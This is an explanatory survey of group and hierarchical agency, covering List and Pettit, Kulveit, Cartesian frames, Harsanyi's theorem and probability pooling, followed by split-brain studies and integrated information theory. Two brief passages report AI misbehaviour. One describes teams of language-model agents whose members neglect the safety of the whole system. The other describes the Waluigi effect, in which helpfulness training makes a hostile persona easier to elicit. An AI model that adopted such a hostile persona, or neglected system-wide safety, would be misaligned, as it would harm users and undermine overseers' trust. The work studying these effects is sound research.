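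Jørgensen and colleagues list other limits of their work. Their models describe equilibria, in which policies have stopped changing, so the models cannot easily describe learning. AI systems that learn together may never reach an equilibrium, because each keeps adjusting to the others and their policies cycle. The researchers also have no general theory of when collective agents will emerge, and they do not claim that agency consists only of rational, goal-driven behaviour. They suggest applying the framework to groups of language models but do not do so in the paper.

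*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares single language-model agents with teams built from the same model. Tests of a single agent did not predict how safely a team would behave. Team members tended to stay within their own tasks, so none of them looked after the safety of the whole system. Teams most reliably behaved like a single agent when one member was in charge of safety and a central coordinator provided a document of safety requirements.

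Under the intentional stance, treating a team as an agent with its members' goals predicted its behaviour poorly until the researchers reorganised it. The original teams may still have been collective agents, because a team could have consistently pursued some other goal. To test this, someone would have to propose such a goal, change what the team's actions achieve, and see whether the members adjust their separate tasks to keep pursuing it.

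## Agents made of agents, and agents that reflect on themselves

"Higher-order agency" can mean two things. One is being a superagent, which is an agent whose components include other agents, called subagents. A political party may be a superagent. The other is having a higher-order attitude, which is an attitude about one of your own attitudes, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want another cigarette. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases something seems to stand above something else and try to direct it.

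The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that higher-order attitudes distinguish persons from other creatures. Many animals want food or rest, but he thought only humans want to have or to lack particular desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may reason well about how to get what he wants but does not care which of his desires he acts on. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) says that people who reflect on themselves create an inner division that lets them form "supervisory desires" about what they notice. He thinks this division also threatens their well-being, partly because it makes spontaneity harder.

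### Neither kind requires the other

The actor–critic pair is a superagent without higher-order attitudes, which makes it a wanton. It pursues whatever earns a reward, and nothing in it evaluates whether reward is worth wanting. List and Pettit's definition allows for this, because none of its three conditions, as *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes them, requires an agent to have attitudes about its own attitudes.

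The unwilling addict has higher-order attitudes, but under List and Pettit's definition he is one agent with conflicting desires rather than two agents, because his craving and his wish to be free of it rely on the same beliefs. If he learns that his dealer has moved, for example, he will want both to go to the new address and to stay away from it.

Some groups may have both kinds of higher-order agency. Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, explains that Pettit treats the ability to regulate one's own attitudes as part of what makes an agent a person, and that groups can have this ability through methods such as the straw-vote procedure. A group can check whether its judgments are consistent without asking whether it should want what it wants, so this checking is not what Frankfurt had in mind. Pettit's account also includes self-control. For example, someone who has decided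 that eating meat is wrong but keeps giving in might shop only in meat-free stores. A company would do something similar if its board decided that the company was too fond of takeovers and delayed every bid by six months.

Townsend objects that describing people as managing their attitudes in this way does not capture how they understand themselves when they make up their minds. This objection is to Pettit's account of persons, and a company could be an agent without being a person in Townsend's sense.

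### What a theory of layered agency would need

Game theory describes how agents at the same level, such as people or countries, deal with one another. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks no equally good mathematics exists for the relation between an agent and the agents it is made of. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* sets three requirements for such a theory.

Above all, the whole and its parts must be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. People make up departments and departments make up companies, so anything the theory builds from people must itself be able to be part of something larger. The theory must also be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels, and its objects must represent intentionality, which includes beliefs and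 goals.

In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit uses a cult to show why conflicts between levels are hard to describe. The cult gains agency as its members lose theirs, but the members approve, and their goals now match the cult's. Comparing goals alone therefore won't reveal the conflict. A family that works well can make both itself and its members more capable. In a cancer, a part stops cooperating with the whole.

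Kulveit also wants to be able to express statements such as "the corporation wants its employees to be more loyal". Social choice theory, which studies voting and similar procedures, describes how members' preferences determine a group's decision, but not how the group influences its members. Models of markets include influence in both directions, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too narrow a form of interaction.

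When a corporation wants loyal employees, it wants to change their attitudes rather than its own, so this desire is not a higher-order attitude. Similarly, a father who wants his son to like vegetables is not reflecting on his own desires.

Kulveit also applies the idea to individual minds, and says some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. A commenter on his post replies that treating a human mind as several agents models it "very poorly", and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. A brain has specialised components, but few of them look much like agents. Filan is also unsure about the psychology. Like Dennett, Kulveit asks whether it is useful to treat the system as an agent. He does not claim to know what separates a real superagent from a mere collection of agents.

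The disagreement depends partly on what a part must do to count as a subagent. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports the AI researcher Richard Ngo's suggestion that a subagent needs situational awareness, which means responding strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. The part of the brain that detects edges would not qualify. The same notes interpret the biologist Michael Levin as holding that there is no sharp line, and that every intelligent system consists of slightly less intelligent ones.

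Levin's view makes it easy to treat whole and part as the same type of thing, but it also makes "subagent" much less informative. The word is worth using only if it helps us predict something that "conflicting desires" does not. Ngo expects goals that can learn from experience to develop strategies for winning conflicts with other goals. If a smoker's craving did this, she might "forget" to buy nicotine patches in just the weeks when they would have worked. An ordinary craving would make her want a cigarette but would not plan ahead against her wish to quit. Without such evidence, the commenter's simpler description of the mind seems better.

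### Combining the choices of a team

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents a mathematical way to combine agents. A Cartesian frame divides the world into an agent, which can choose freely among a set of acts A, and an environment with a set of possible states E. An act and a state together determine one outcome in a set W, so a frame is a table with acts as rows, states as columns and outcomes as entries.

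Suppose Ana and Ben are moving a sofa. Each can lift or wait, and the stairs may be dry or wet. The team has four possible acts, one for each combination of the two people's choices, and faces two possible states of the stairs. Ana alone has two acts and faces four possible states, because Ben's choice is now part of her environment. If X is the set of Ana's acts, Y the set of Ben's and Z the states of the stairs, the two tables are

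$$\text{team: } (X\times Y)\times Z\to W,\qquad \text{Ana: } X\times(Y\times Z)\to W.$$

Both contain the same eight entries. Garrabrant and colleagues call Ana a "multiplicative" subagent because multiplying the members' sets of acts together gives the team's set. The team can also do things that neither member can do alone, such as lifting the sofa off the ground.

An "additive" subagent faces the same environment as the superagent but has fewer options. For example, a driver who commits to avoiding the country road becomes an additive subagent of the driver she was before. She is not a component of her earlier self, so "subagent" here covers more than components. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency combines the two kinds. One first rules out some of the superagent's acts, then divides control over the rest among the members of a team.

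This framework meets Kulveit's requirement about types, since Ana, the team and the removal company can all be the agents of Cartesian frames. But Kulveit tells Filan that the objects in these frames have no goals or desires, so the framework cannot express what it means for a company to want loyal staff. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work.

Because Cartesian frames don't include goals, almost any set of agents can also form a team. For example, we could treat the two players in a chess game as a single agent whose acts are their pairs of moves. The resulting table would be correct, but the players would still want opposite things. A Cartesian frame therefore specifies which acts a superagent would have if it existed, but we need another test to establish whether it does.

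### One goal, different information

Members of a group who share a goal rarely share all their information, but Wentworth argues in *Distributed Decisions* that they can still form a single agent in an important sense. His example is a group of friends who want to watch the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. He checks Netflix while a friend looks through her parents' DVDs. She doesn't find it there and, not knowing that he has already checked Netflix, checks it herself.

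A person who looked in the same place twice would probably have forgotten the first search. For the friends, the repetition may be sensible, because checking again can be quicker than asking and waiting for a reply. Wentworth's rule is that each decision should maximise the expected value of the shared goal given the information available to whoever makes it:

$$\max_{a_i}\ \mathbb{E}[\,u(X)\mid y_i\,].$$

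Here X is the outcome, u measures how well it meets the shared goal, and yᵢ is the information behind decision aᵢ, together with expectations about what the others will do. Someone who knows that the film is not on Netflix can ignore every possibility in which it is, because her present choice makes no difference in those cases. Wentworth calls a system that follows this rule a "distributed Bayesian agent", and its parts never need to pool their knowledge.

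A company works in a similar way. A cashier in New York does not need to know what happens at station 13 of an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if the work there costs ten cents more per item, the company's shops must charge about ten cents more, and if the line stops for a day, they may have 10,000 fewer items to sell. Wentworth suggests that quantities such as money and stock are the small summaries that connect many local decisions.

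One commenter doubts that the friends reason this way, since people may check Netflix simply because they already pay for it or think of it first. A more serious problem is that a group can satisfy the rule and still do much worse than a single agent would. The two colleagues stuck with the old computer program satisfy it, because each expects the other not to switch. To do as well as a single agent could, the members must make good separate decisions and also choose their plans together.

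Limited communication may also simplify a group's goals. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people cannot agree on complicated values, so they fall back on the simplest aim, keeping the group going. Its examples include communist states that turned to nationalism. The conjecture is plausible for some large organisations, but there is little evidence for it. Groups that care little about their own survival tend to disappear, so the ones that remain would look devoted to survival even if size had no effect on their goals.

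### Adding up different goals

Wentworth's friends all want the same film. When members want different things, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 severely limits how a rational group can combine their goals. Suppose that each member ranks risky prospects by their expected utility, that the group does so too, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

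$$U=c+\sum_i w_i u_i.$$

If the group also prefers any prospect that some member prefers and none opposes, the weights can all be positive.

Ngo thinks that this leaves too few ways for agents to combine, and his example is a dispute over cake. Say that Alice and Bob have ten identical cakes, and each one's utility is the number of cakes he or she gets. If Alice gets a cakes and the weights are 0.51 for her and 0.49 for Bob, then

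$$U=0.51a+0.49(10-a)=4.9+0.02a.$$

Moving a cake from Bob to Alice raises the total by 0.02, so Alice gets all ten. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets them all. With equal weights, the total is 5 however they divide the cakes, so even the smallest bribe could persuade the joint agent to give everything to one of them.

Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cakes, but an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. If Alice's weight is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, giving Alice everything is worth 5.1 and giving Bob everything is worth 4.9. The toss is worth 5.0, so the joint agent would rather give the cakes to Alice. It also cannot value fairness between the two for its own sake, because only the weighted sum counts. Even if they tossed a coin, the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

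Ngo proposes "coalitional agency" instead. On this view, an agent consists of subagents that both cooperate and compete, united by a decision procedure that each does best by following. One example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice divides the ten cakes into two piles and Bob picks one, she will make two piles of five, and they don't have to agree on weights. The procedure is less reliable when tastes differ. If Alice knows that Bob cares only about the one chocolate cake, she can put it in a pile by itself and keep the other nine.

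For more complicated agents, Ngo suggests using prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs, auctions to choose actions, and votes to settle values. The betting market that removed contradictions from its own prices had something like beliefs but no goals. In Ngo's design, the votes would supply the goals. He describes the idea as tentative.

Commenters defended the weighted sum. One pointed out that if Alice and Bob value each additional cake as much as the last, they should not mind taking risks. Suppose they have £60 to spend, and cakes will cost £2 each for one of them and £6 each for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the money equally, each gets 15 cakes or 5, an average of 10. If they spend it all on whoever gets the lower price, each gets 30 or none, an average of 15, so both should agree to this in advance.

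If each additional cake adds less utility than the last, maximizing the weighted sum divides the cakes between Alice and Bob. For example, when each person's utility is the square root of their number of cakes, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give Alice 5.2 cakes and Bob 4.8. The extreme result in Ngo's example comes from the linear utilities as much as from Harsanyi's theorem.

Ngo accepted these points but replied that they depend on idealised bargaining. Alice and Bob each have a reason to misreport how much their cakes cost, and whoever learns they will get nothing has a reason to break the deal. An outsider could also interfere. For example, a friend of Alice's might sell the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's share of the money to Alice.

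Another commenter argued that two agents who merge should not accept an arrangement if another would be better for both. The arrangements that meet this condition are generally those that maximise a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights. A third commenter thought it unnecessary to build an agent out of a coalition, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and do what their coalition would endorse.

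The defenders seem right about what fully informed members would agree to if someone could enforce the agreement. Ngo's proposal is more useful for members who can lie or leave, as people in firms and political parties can. But he has not yet shown that markets, auctions and votes would combine into a system with stable goals, and a group could follow a fair procedure and still keep changing its aims.

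### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a more precise theory of how agents combine. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes. These probabilities describe both what the agent expects and what it favours. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because training usually rewards neural networks according to the logarithm of the probability they give to the right answer.

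To combine agents, one multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to the power of that agent's weight, and then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights βᵢ add up to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities do too. This "logarithmic pooling" produces another set of probabilities, so the group and its members are the same type of object, as Kulveit requires. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

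Suppose two diners with equal weights are choosing a restaurant. Both strongly favour Thai food but disagree about the alternatives. The last column gives each diner's expected utility, which is negative because the logarithm of a probability below one is negative. Figures closer to zero are better.

| | Thai | Italian | Indian | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diner alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
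| Second diner alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |

Both diners gain from the logarithmic pool and lose from the simple average. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging, even with unequal weights, can never benefit one member without harming another. Averaging amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide, which can be very bad for everyone else.

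They also prove that when only two outcomes are possible, logarithmic pooling cannot benefit both of two agents who disagree, because the pooled probability always lies between their own. If one diner gives Thai food 90 per cent and the other gives it 60, with Italian as the only alternative, the pool makes Thai less likely than the first diner wants. With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit, as the diners do, because pooling can move probability from the options they disagree about to the one they share.

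Some agents cannot all benefit from pooling their probabilities, whatever their weights. If one diner gives Thai food 98 per cent and the other gives Italian 98 per cent, the pooled probabilities of the two cuisines still cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. At least one diner's favourite will therefore end up with 50 per cent or less, and that diner will lose by pooling.

A superagent can also gain from joining a larger group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a trade union might benefit from an alliance that harms one of its branches. This result lets the theory describe a conflict between levels, which is part of the expressiveness Kulveit wants.

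The measure of benefit is rather generous, however. The diners gain because the pool is more decisive than either of them alone. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain equals

$$H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i),$$

where H is entropy and KL measures how far the pool's probabilities differ from the member's. The first diner could do much better by ignoring the second and always choosing Thai, which would give her an expected utility of −0.105. So part of what looks like a benefit of cooperation is a benefit of being less random.

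Using the same probabilities for beliefs and goals also loses information that List and Pettit's definition requires. A farmer may expect a dry summer but want a wet one. If a single number represents both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she wants it, the theory cannot describe her.

Being able to decompose a system into subagents this way is also no evidence that it really contains them. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of nonzero probabilities can result from pooling any number of different subagents. They accept that the components in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable part of a neural network.

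This matters for their main application, the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's rival in the video games. People have found that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile persona. Lee and colleagues prove that if someone strengthens a friendly component while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, an opposing component must also gain weight, unless other friendly components lose some. Similarly, a driver who presses harder on the accelerator but keeps to the same speed must also press the brake. They also prove that, for small changes, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the friendly one alone. Whether this would help with a real model depends on whether the model has components like these.

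### Substances and aggregates

*Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* (2025), an online proposal about people closely joined to highly capable AI, tries to distinguish real unities from mere coalitions. It calls a combination a "substance being" if it meets five conditions and an "aggregate being" if it fails any. Each level of the combination's thinking must be able to influence what the whole does, and be influenced by it ("agency permeability"). The combination must also have a single standpoint on what it wants ("normative closure"), criteria for remaining the same being through change, clear rules about what belongs to it, and subsystems that all help to maintain the whole ("homeostatic unity").

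According to the proposal, a person together with the economy does not even reach these conditions, because the parts must first identify with one another and the link between a person and the economy is too impersonal for that. A person together with a corporation may be an aggregate but not a substance, because it lacks normative closure and homeostatic unity. An employee can reasonably want more rest than the corporation wants to give her, whereas a similar conflict within one person would, according to the proposal, be a sign of illness.

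The distinction therefore depends mainly on normative closure and homeostatic unity. The conditions about persistence and boundaries do little to separate the two kinds of being, since any registered company with a payroll has rules about both. The proposal illustrates agency permeability with a driver who switches between deliberate decisions and habit, but gives no argument that a unified agent needs it. According to the proposal, its author arrived at this condition through exchanges with o3, an AI model, and designed all five to fit a typical human being in 2025. Humans therefore meet the conditions by design, which gives us no reason to expect every unified agent to resemble them.

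Normative closure also needs a clearer definition. If it rules out inner conflict, Frankfurt's unwilling addict is only an aggregate, but if it requires only some way of settling what to do, many corporations meet it. The verdict also concerns only the combination of a person and a corporation. An employee's private life is a good reason to deny that she and her employer make up one agent, but not to deny that the employer is itself an agent.

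### One action and two agents

If a trader sells a bond on her firm's instructions, both she and the firm have sold it, but only one sale takes place. Treating the firm's action as a separate event from the trader's would count that sale twice.

The tables for Ana and Ben avoid this mistake because each includes Ben's lifting only once, as part of what the agent does in the team's table and as part of the environment in Ana's. Double counting begins only if someone mixes the two tables, for example by asking whether the whole team could lift the sofa if Ben helped. Causal abstraction avoids the problem in a similar way, since the simple model replaces the actor and the critic with one decision-maker rather than adding one alongside them.

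Lee and colleagues' theory has an equivalent rule for influence. Suppose a union has a weight of 0.6 in an alliance, and someone replaces it with two equal branches whose pooled probabilities match the union's. If each branch gets a weight of 0.3, the alliance's probabilities stay the same. If the union kept its 0.6 and each branch also got 0.3, the union's members would have twice the influence they should.

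Blame does not divide up like this. If the sale was illegal, the trader and the firm may both be fully responsible for the same sale, and fining the firm need not reduce the trader's punishment.

Even if the trader's own actions were enough to complete the sale, the firm's goal may also help explain it, depending on what would have happened without her. If a colleague would have sold the bond had she been ill that day, the firm's goal explains why the sale took place at all, while her own choices explain why it happened at 10:04 rather than after lunch.

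## One agent and one conscious subject

A trader may feel nervous when she sells a bond for her firm. The firm also sells the bond, but most people would say that only the trader feels anything. The number of agents in a system depends partly on how finely one describes it, which is why the actor and the critic can be two agents and also one. The number of conscious subjects doesn't seem to depend on the description in this way. If the trader has a headache and her colleague feels fine, describing their office more coarsely doesn't make them share the headache.

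### Unity of action, access and experience

A system has unity of action when its parts carry out a single coordinated course of action. It has unity of access when information that reaches one part is available to the rest for speech, memory and the control of movement. It has unity of experience when all the experiences that arise in it belong to a single subject. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about the evidence, uses "unified consciousness" to mean unity of experience.

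Two people carrying a sofa can act as one agent although neither sees what the other sees. The political party whose three wings tied had unity of access because every member could read the minutes, but it had no programme to carry out. A person who is dreaming has a single point of view without doing anything. The FBI can have unity of access even if it has no experiences to unify.

It is harder to say whether experience can be unified when access is not. This would require someone to see two words from a single point of view but be unable to compare them or report them together. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* discusses several philosophers, including Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, who have defended the view that split-brain patients are in this condition.

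### Dividing the brain

Split-brain surgery, first performed in the 1940s, cuts the corpus callosum, the main link between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech.

From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues used this arrangement to show a picture to one hemisphere at a time. The patient looked at the centre of a screen while the picture appeared on one side. He could name a picture on the right but said he had seen nothing when it was on the left, even though his left hand could pick out the correct object from a selection. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and could not explain why. When another team flashed a digit on his left, he worked out what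 it was by guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the answer was higher or lower.

De Haan and colleagues point out that the game, which looks like a conversation between two people, may only have helped Joe find the word for a digit he knew but had trouble saying. Patients also behave normally in company and report feeling unchanged by the operation, although nobody has observed their lives outside the laboratory in much detail.

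Even in the laboratory, the division is incomplete. Most patients cannot tell whether shapes on the two sides match, but they can tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. They also see movement when a dot on one side is replaced by a dot on the other.

Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, went further and argued that the operation divides perception but not consciousness. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. In five experiments, according to The Psychologist, the patients located, identified or compared shapes and pictures by speaking or pointing. They could not compare shapes across the midline, but they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and could say where and what it was far more accurately than chance. It made no difference whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or the right.

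One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, and chose words for them better when they appeared on the right. This suggests that the hemispheres were still processing the pictures separately. If each hemisphere were also a separate perceiver with its own means of answering, the left hand should have had an advantage for pictures on the left, but it had none.

Pinto and colleagues also looked at the trials on which the patients were most confident, to check that they consciously saw the pictures, and found the same pattern. But confidence may be a poor guide. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of one of these patients, found that he was very bad at matching pictures across the midline but very confident in his answers. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly, step by step.

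Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) suggest that the hemispheres may pass each other cues through the body, which would not require a single perceiver. One hemisphere could use a slight movement of the eyes or face, too small for an experimenter to notice, to detect where the other has seen something. Other researchers point to nerve pathways deeper in the brain, which surgeons leave intact, and to the partial control that each hemisphere has over the arm on its own side. All these explanations could be true at once.

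### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, examined how much of the corpus callosum the brain needs to pass information between hemispheres. They compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one, BT, who had kept about a centimetre at the back. Each test had a version that a single hemisphere could manage and a version that required information to cross between hemispheres. The table gives the number of correct answers.

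| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Say how many fingers are on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Locate a touch using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
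| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers had expected BT to do well only on visual tasks, because the surviving fibres mostly link visual areas, but he did well on every task. TJ's results contrasted most sharply with his. She said she felt nothing in her left hand, yet she could locate touches on it perfectly when she answered with that hand. When her right hand could not arrange coloured blocks into simple patterns, she blamed her eyesight, but her left hand then completed most of the patterns easily.

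Some of the other results are weak because they come from only three or five trials. Bekir and colleagues diagnose a disconnection when a patient beats chance on the easy version of a test but not on the version that requires crossing. With so few trials, a patient can have some ability and still fail to beat chance. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, when guessing would have given him about one, and still counted as disconnected. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 is much better evidence.

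BT took the full set of tests about seven years after his operation, whereas the other three patients were tested between six months and three years after theirs. Earlier patients with similar remnants, tested within six months, had lost some kinds of transfer. BT's brain may therefore have learned to send touch and language through fibres that once carried mostly vision. All four patients still had the deeper pathways, so those pathways alone do not seem to be enough.

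Bekir and colleagues say that BT has "functional unity", which is another name for unity of access. The study shows that a small channel can support much of this unity. TJ's answers do not settle the separate question of whether she has one point of view or two.

### How many minds?

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered five ways of counting a split-brain patient's minds and rejected them all. On two of them, only the left hemisphere has a mind, and the right either responds automatically or has a few experiences that belong to no mind. Nagel thought the right hemisphere was too capable for either to be true. It understands simple words, recognises objects and guides a hand to find them, and we would credit a patient with a mind if it were the only hemisphere she had left.

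The patient might instead have two minds, but that makes it hard to understand why the patient gets through an ordinary day as one person. Nagel also could not imagine a single mind that has both sets of experiences at once and cannot bring them together. Finally, the patient might have one mind in everyday life and two during experiments. But the experimenter only controls what each hemisphere sees, which hardly seems enough to create a mind and then remove it.

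Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits the evidence from split-brain patients. The ordinary idea of a single subject assumes that action, access and experience are unified, and in these patients they are not. He suspected that this idea might be less secure than we think even for people with undivided brains, whose unity also depends on how well their parts work together.

Some philosophers have defended one of the options he rejected. Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that some human beings do have two conscious minds. Everyday behaviour is not strong evidence against this, because two minds that shared a body, a past and, through eye movements, nearly everything they saw would usually want to do the same thing. Bayne has suggested instead that a patient has a single stream of experience that switches quickly between the hemispheres. That could explain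 why TJ's left hand located a touch at one moment and she denied feeling anything at another. It is less convincing when both hemispheres seem to be active at once, as when Joe guessed aloud and his hand corrected him, though even then his speech and his hand alternated.

BT's case makes it harder to defend either answer, one mind or two. Suppose he has one mind now and would have two after a surgeon cut his last centimetre of fibres one by one. Then either cutting a single fibre turns one mind into two, or there is a stage in between when he has neither exactly one mind nor exactly two. De Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence was not yet enough to decide between one subject and two, and that the answer might lie in between.

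iCog's *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* points out that we don't find this puzzling elsewhere, since most things are both a single whole and a collection of parts. A deck is one deck and 52 cards. This is a good answer for agents. For subjects, it has to explain what happens to the headache. If a whole brain and each of its hemispheres are all subjects, then either one headache has several owners or there are several headaches where the patient complains of one.

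### The need to act with one body

Perhaps the need to act unifies a person, and we don't need to look for an underlying subject. *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (Korsgaard, 1989) developed this view in reply to Derek Parfit, who had used split-brain cases to argue that personal identity is not a deep fact. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to your limbs, the two sides of your body would try to do different things and you would achieve nothing. Because you have to act and have only one body, your parts must somehow reach a decision.

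Korsgaard adds that when people deliberate, they choose between desires on the basis of reasons rather than waiting to see which desire is strongest, and so identify with some way of choosing. People need to be unified over time too, because careers and friendships take years. She reverses the usual explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

Like Rovane, Korsgaard accepts agents of different sizes. A nation is a group with a shared history, and it becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of settling conflicts and making plans. People who live in the same territory badly need such a way, and the psychological functions that share a body need one even more.

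A group without a body is often under less pressure to become one agent. One desk at a trading firm can buy a bond while another desk sells it, and the firm loses only the fees. A team of language models can copy its files and follow two plans at once, which nobody with a single body can do. A honeybee swarm is more like a person in this respect, since it has one queen and cannot settle in two trees. So the pressure comes from whatever the parts share and cannot divide, such as a body, a queen or a bank account. Korsgaard can accept this, because she says the basic unit of action might be different if our technology were different.

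But a system can need to act as one agent and fail to do so, as the tied party did when it needed a programme and had none. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) criticises the general strategy of answering Parfit on practical grounds. Korsgaard's argument looks stronger as an explanation of why bodies so reliably produce single agents than as a proof that each body contains one.

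She also applies it to consciousness. In her view, the unity of consciousness is just the ability to coordinate conscious activities such as looking, remembering and moving. When a split-brain patient's left hemisphere turns the neck to look at something, the right hemisphere feels the tug and looks too. This kind of communication does not require a common subject, and two people who communicate well can become a single agent for a particular activity.

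That last point is a problem for her account. If Ana and Ben carry their sofa downstairs in perfect coordination, the pain in Ana's back is still not Ben's. Coordination can briefly make them one agent without making them one subject. The unity of experience must therefore involve more than coordination, or at least a kind of coordination that Ana and Ben lack.

### What phi measures

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed, associates consciousness with an extra ingredient, the degree to which the parts of a physical system determine one another's next states. The theory's measure of this degree is called phi (Φ). Measures of synergy can be calculated from records of a system's ordinary behaviour, but Φ depends on what would happen if someone set some of the parts at random.

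List explains a simplified version that he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Divide the system's components into two groups, A and B. Fix the present state of A, set B at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state is, averaged over the possible states of A:

$$EI(B\to A)=H(Y_A\mid X_A),$$

where X is a present state, Y is the next state and H is entropy. Then do the same in the other direction. After trying every division and allowing for the sizes of the groups, choose the one across which they influence each other least. For that division,

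$$\Phi = EI(A\to B)+EI(B\to A).$$

Suppose two lamps each switch to whatever state the other was just in. Randomising either lamp makes the other's next state completely uncertain, so Φ is 2 bits. If each lamp instead alternates between on and off regardless of the other's state, Φ is zero.

In a purely feedforward system, influence runs from one layer to the next and never returns. Suppose a sensor controls an alarm and the alarm has no effect on the sensor. The simplified formula gives this pair 1 bit because it adds the two directions together. Later versions of the theory measure what a system would lose if influence were cut in a single direction. They give the pair zero, because cutting the alarm's influence on the sensor removes nothing. A similar cut is possible in any feedforward network, however large, so all such networks get zero.

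Some evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce experience, which the theory explains by its less integrated wiring. Researchers have also tested how people's brains respond to magnetic pulses. In conscious people, a pulse sets off a complex pattern of activity across the cortex, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response either stays local or is widespread but uniform.

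These findings fit the idea that integration matters for consciousness, though nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. Aaronson argues that high integration cannot be enough, because a machine that did only a certain kind of routine calculation could have an enormous Φ. Φ also doesn't depend on what a system thinks, so for a team of language models it would depend on the physical wiring of the computers, not on how well the copies understand one another's messages.

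### A rule against overlapping subjects

The theory avoids the problem of the headache with several owners by forbidding conscious systems to overlap. According to its exclusion postulate, when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. On this view, the cortex is conscious but the whole brain, which includes it, is not. A committee of conscious people is not conscious either, as long as each member has a higher Φ than the committee.

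This rule would make subjects very different from agents, since an employee and the company she works for can both be agents. However, Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, uses an election to show that the rule has odd consequences. If a ballot had so many questions that the electorate became more integrated than any voter's brain, every voter would lose consciousness but continue to walk and talk exactly as before. As the electorate grew, at some point one more postal vote would make every voter unconscious.

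The rule applies in the same way to BT's last fibres. At some point in the imaginary operation, the Φ of one hemisphere would overtake that of the whole, and one subject would suddenly become two, or one and a remainder. Defenders can accept sharp changes that nobody could notice, but they then need a good reason for the rule. Tononi's main reasons are that we should not multiply subjects unnecessarily and that it is absurd to think that two people in conversation form a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that Tononi cannot fairly appeal to absurdity when his own theory gives a tiny amount of consciousness to a light sensor.

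### Taking out the loops

A machine that flips a switch whenever a coin lands heads uses a loop, because the switch's next position depends on its present one. A chain of gates can do the same job for three tosses without a loop. Each gate combines one toss with the previous gate's result, and the last gate gives the final position. One can "unfold" any network this way for a fixed number of steps by giving each step its own copy of the parts.

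Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this fact against integrated information theory in 2019. Suppose someone unfolded a person's brain into a huge feedforward network. The network would answer every question as she does, including "Are you in pain?", but its Φ would be zero. Scientists learn whether people are conscious from what they say and do, so such experiments could not show that she has experiences and the network has none. Either reports are good evidence and the theory is wrong about the network, or they are not and it is unclear how anyone could test the theory.

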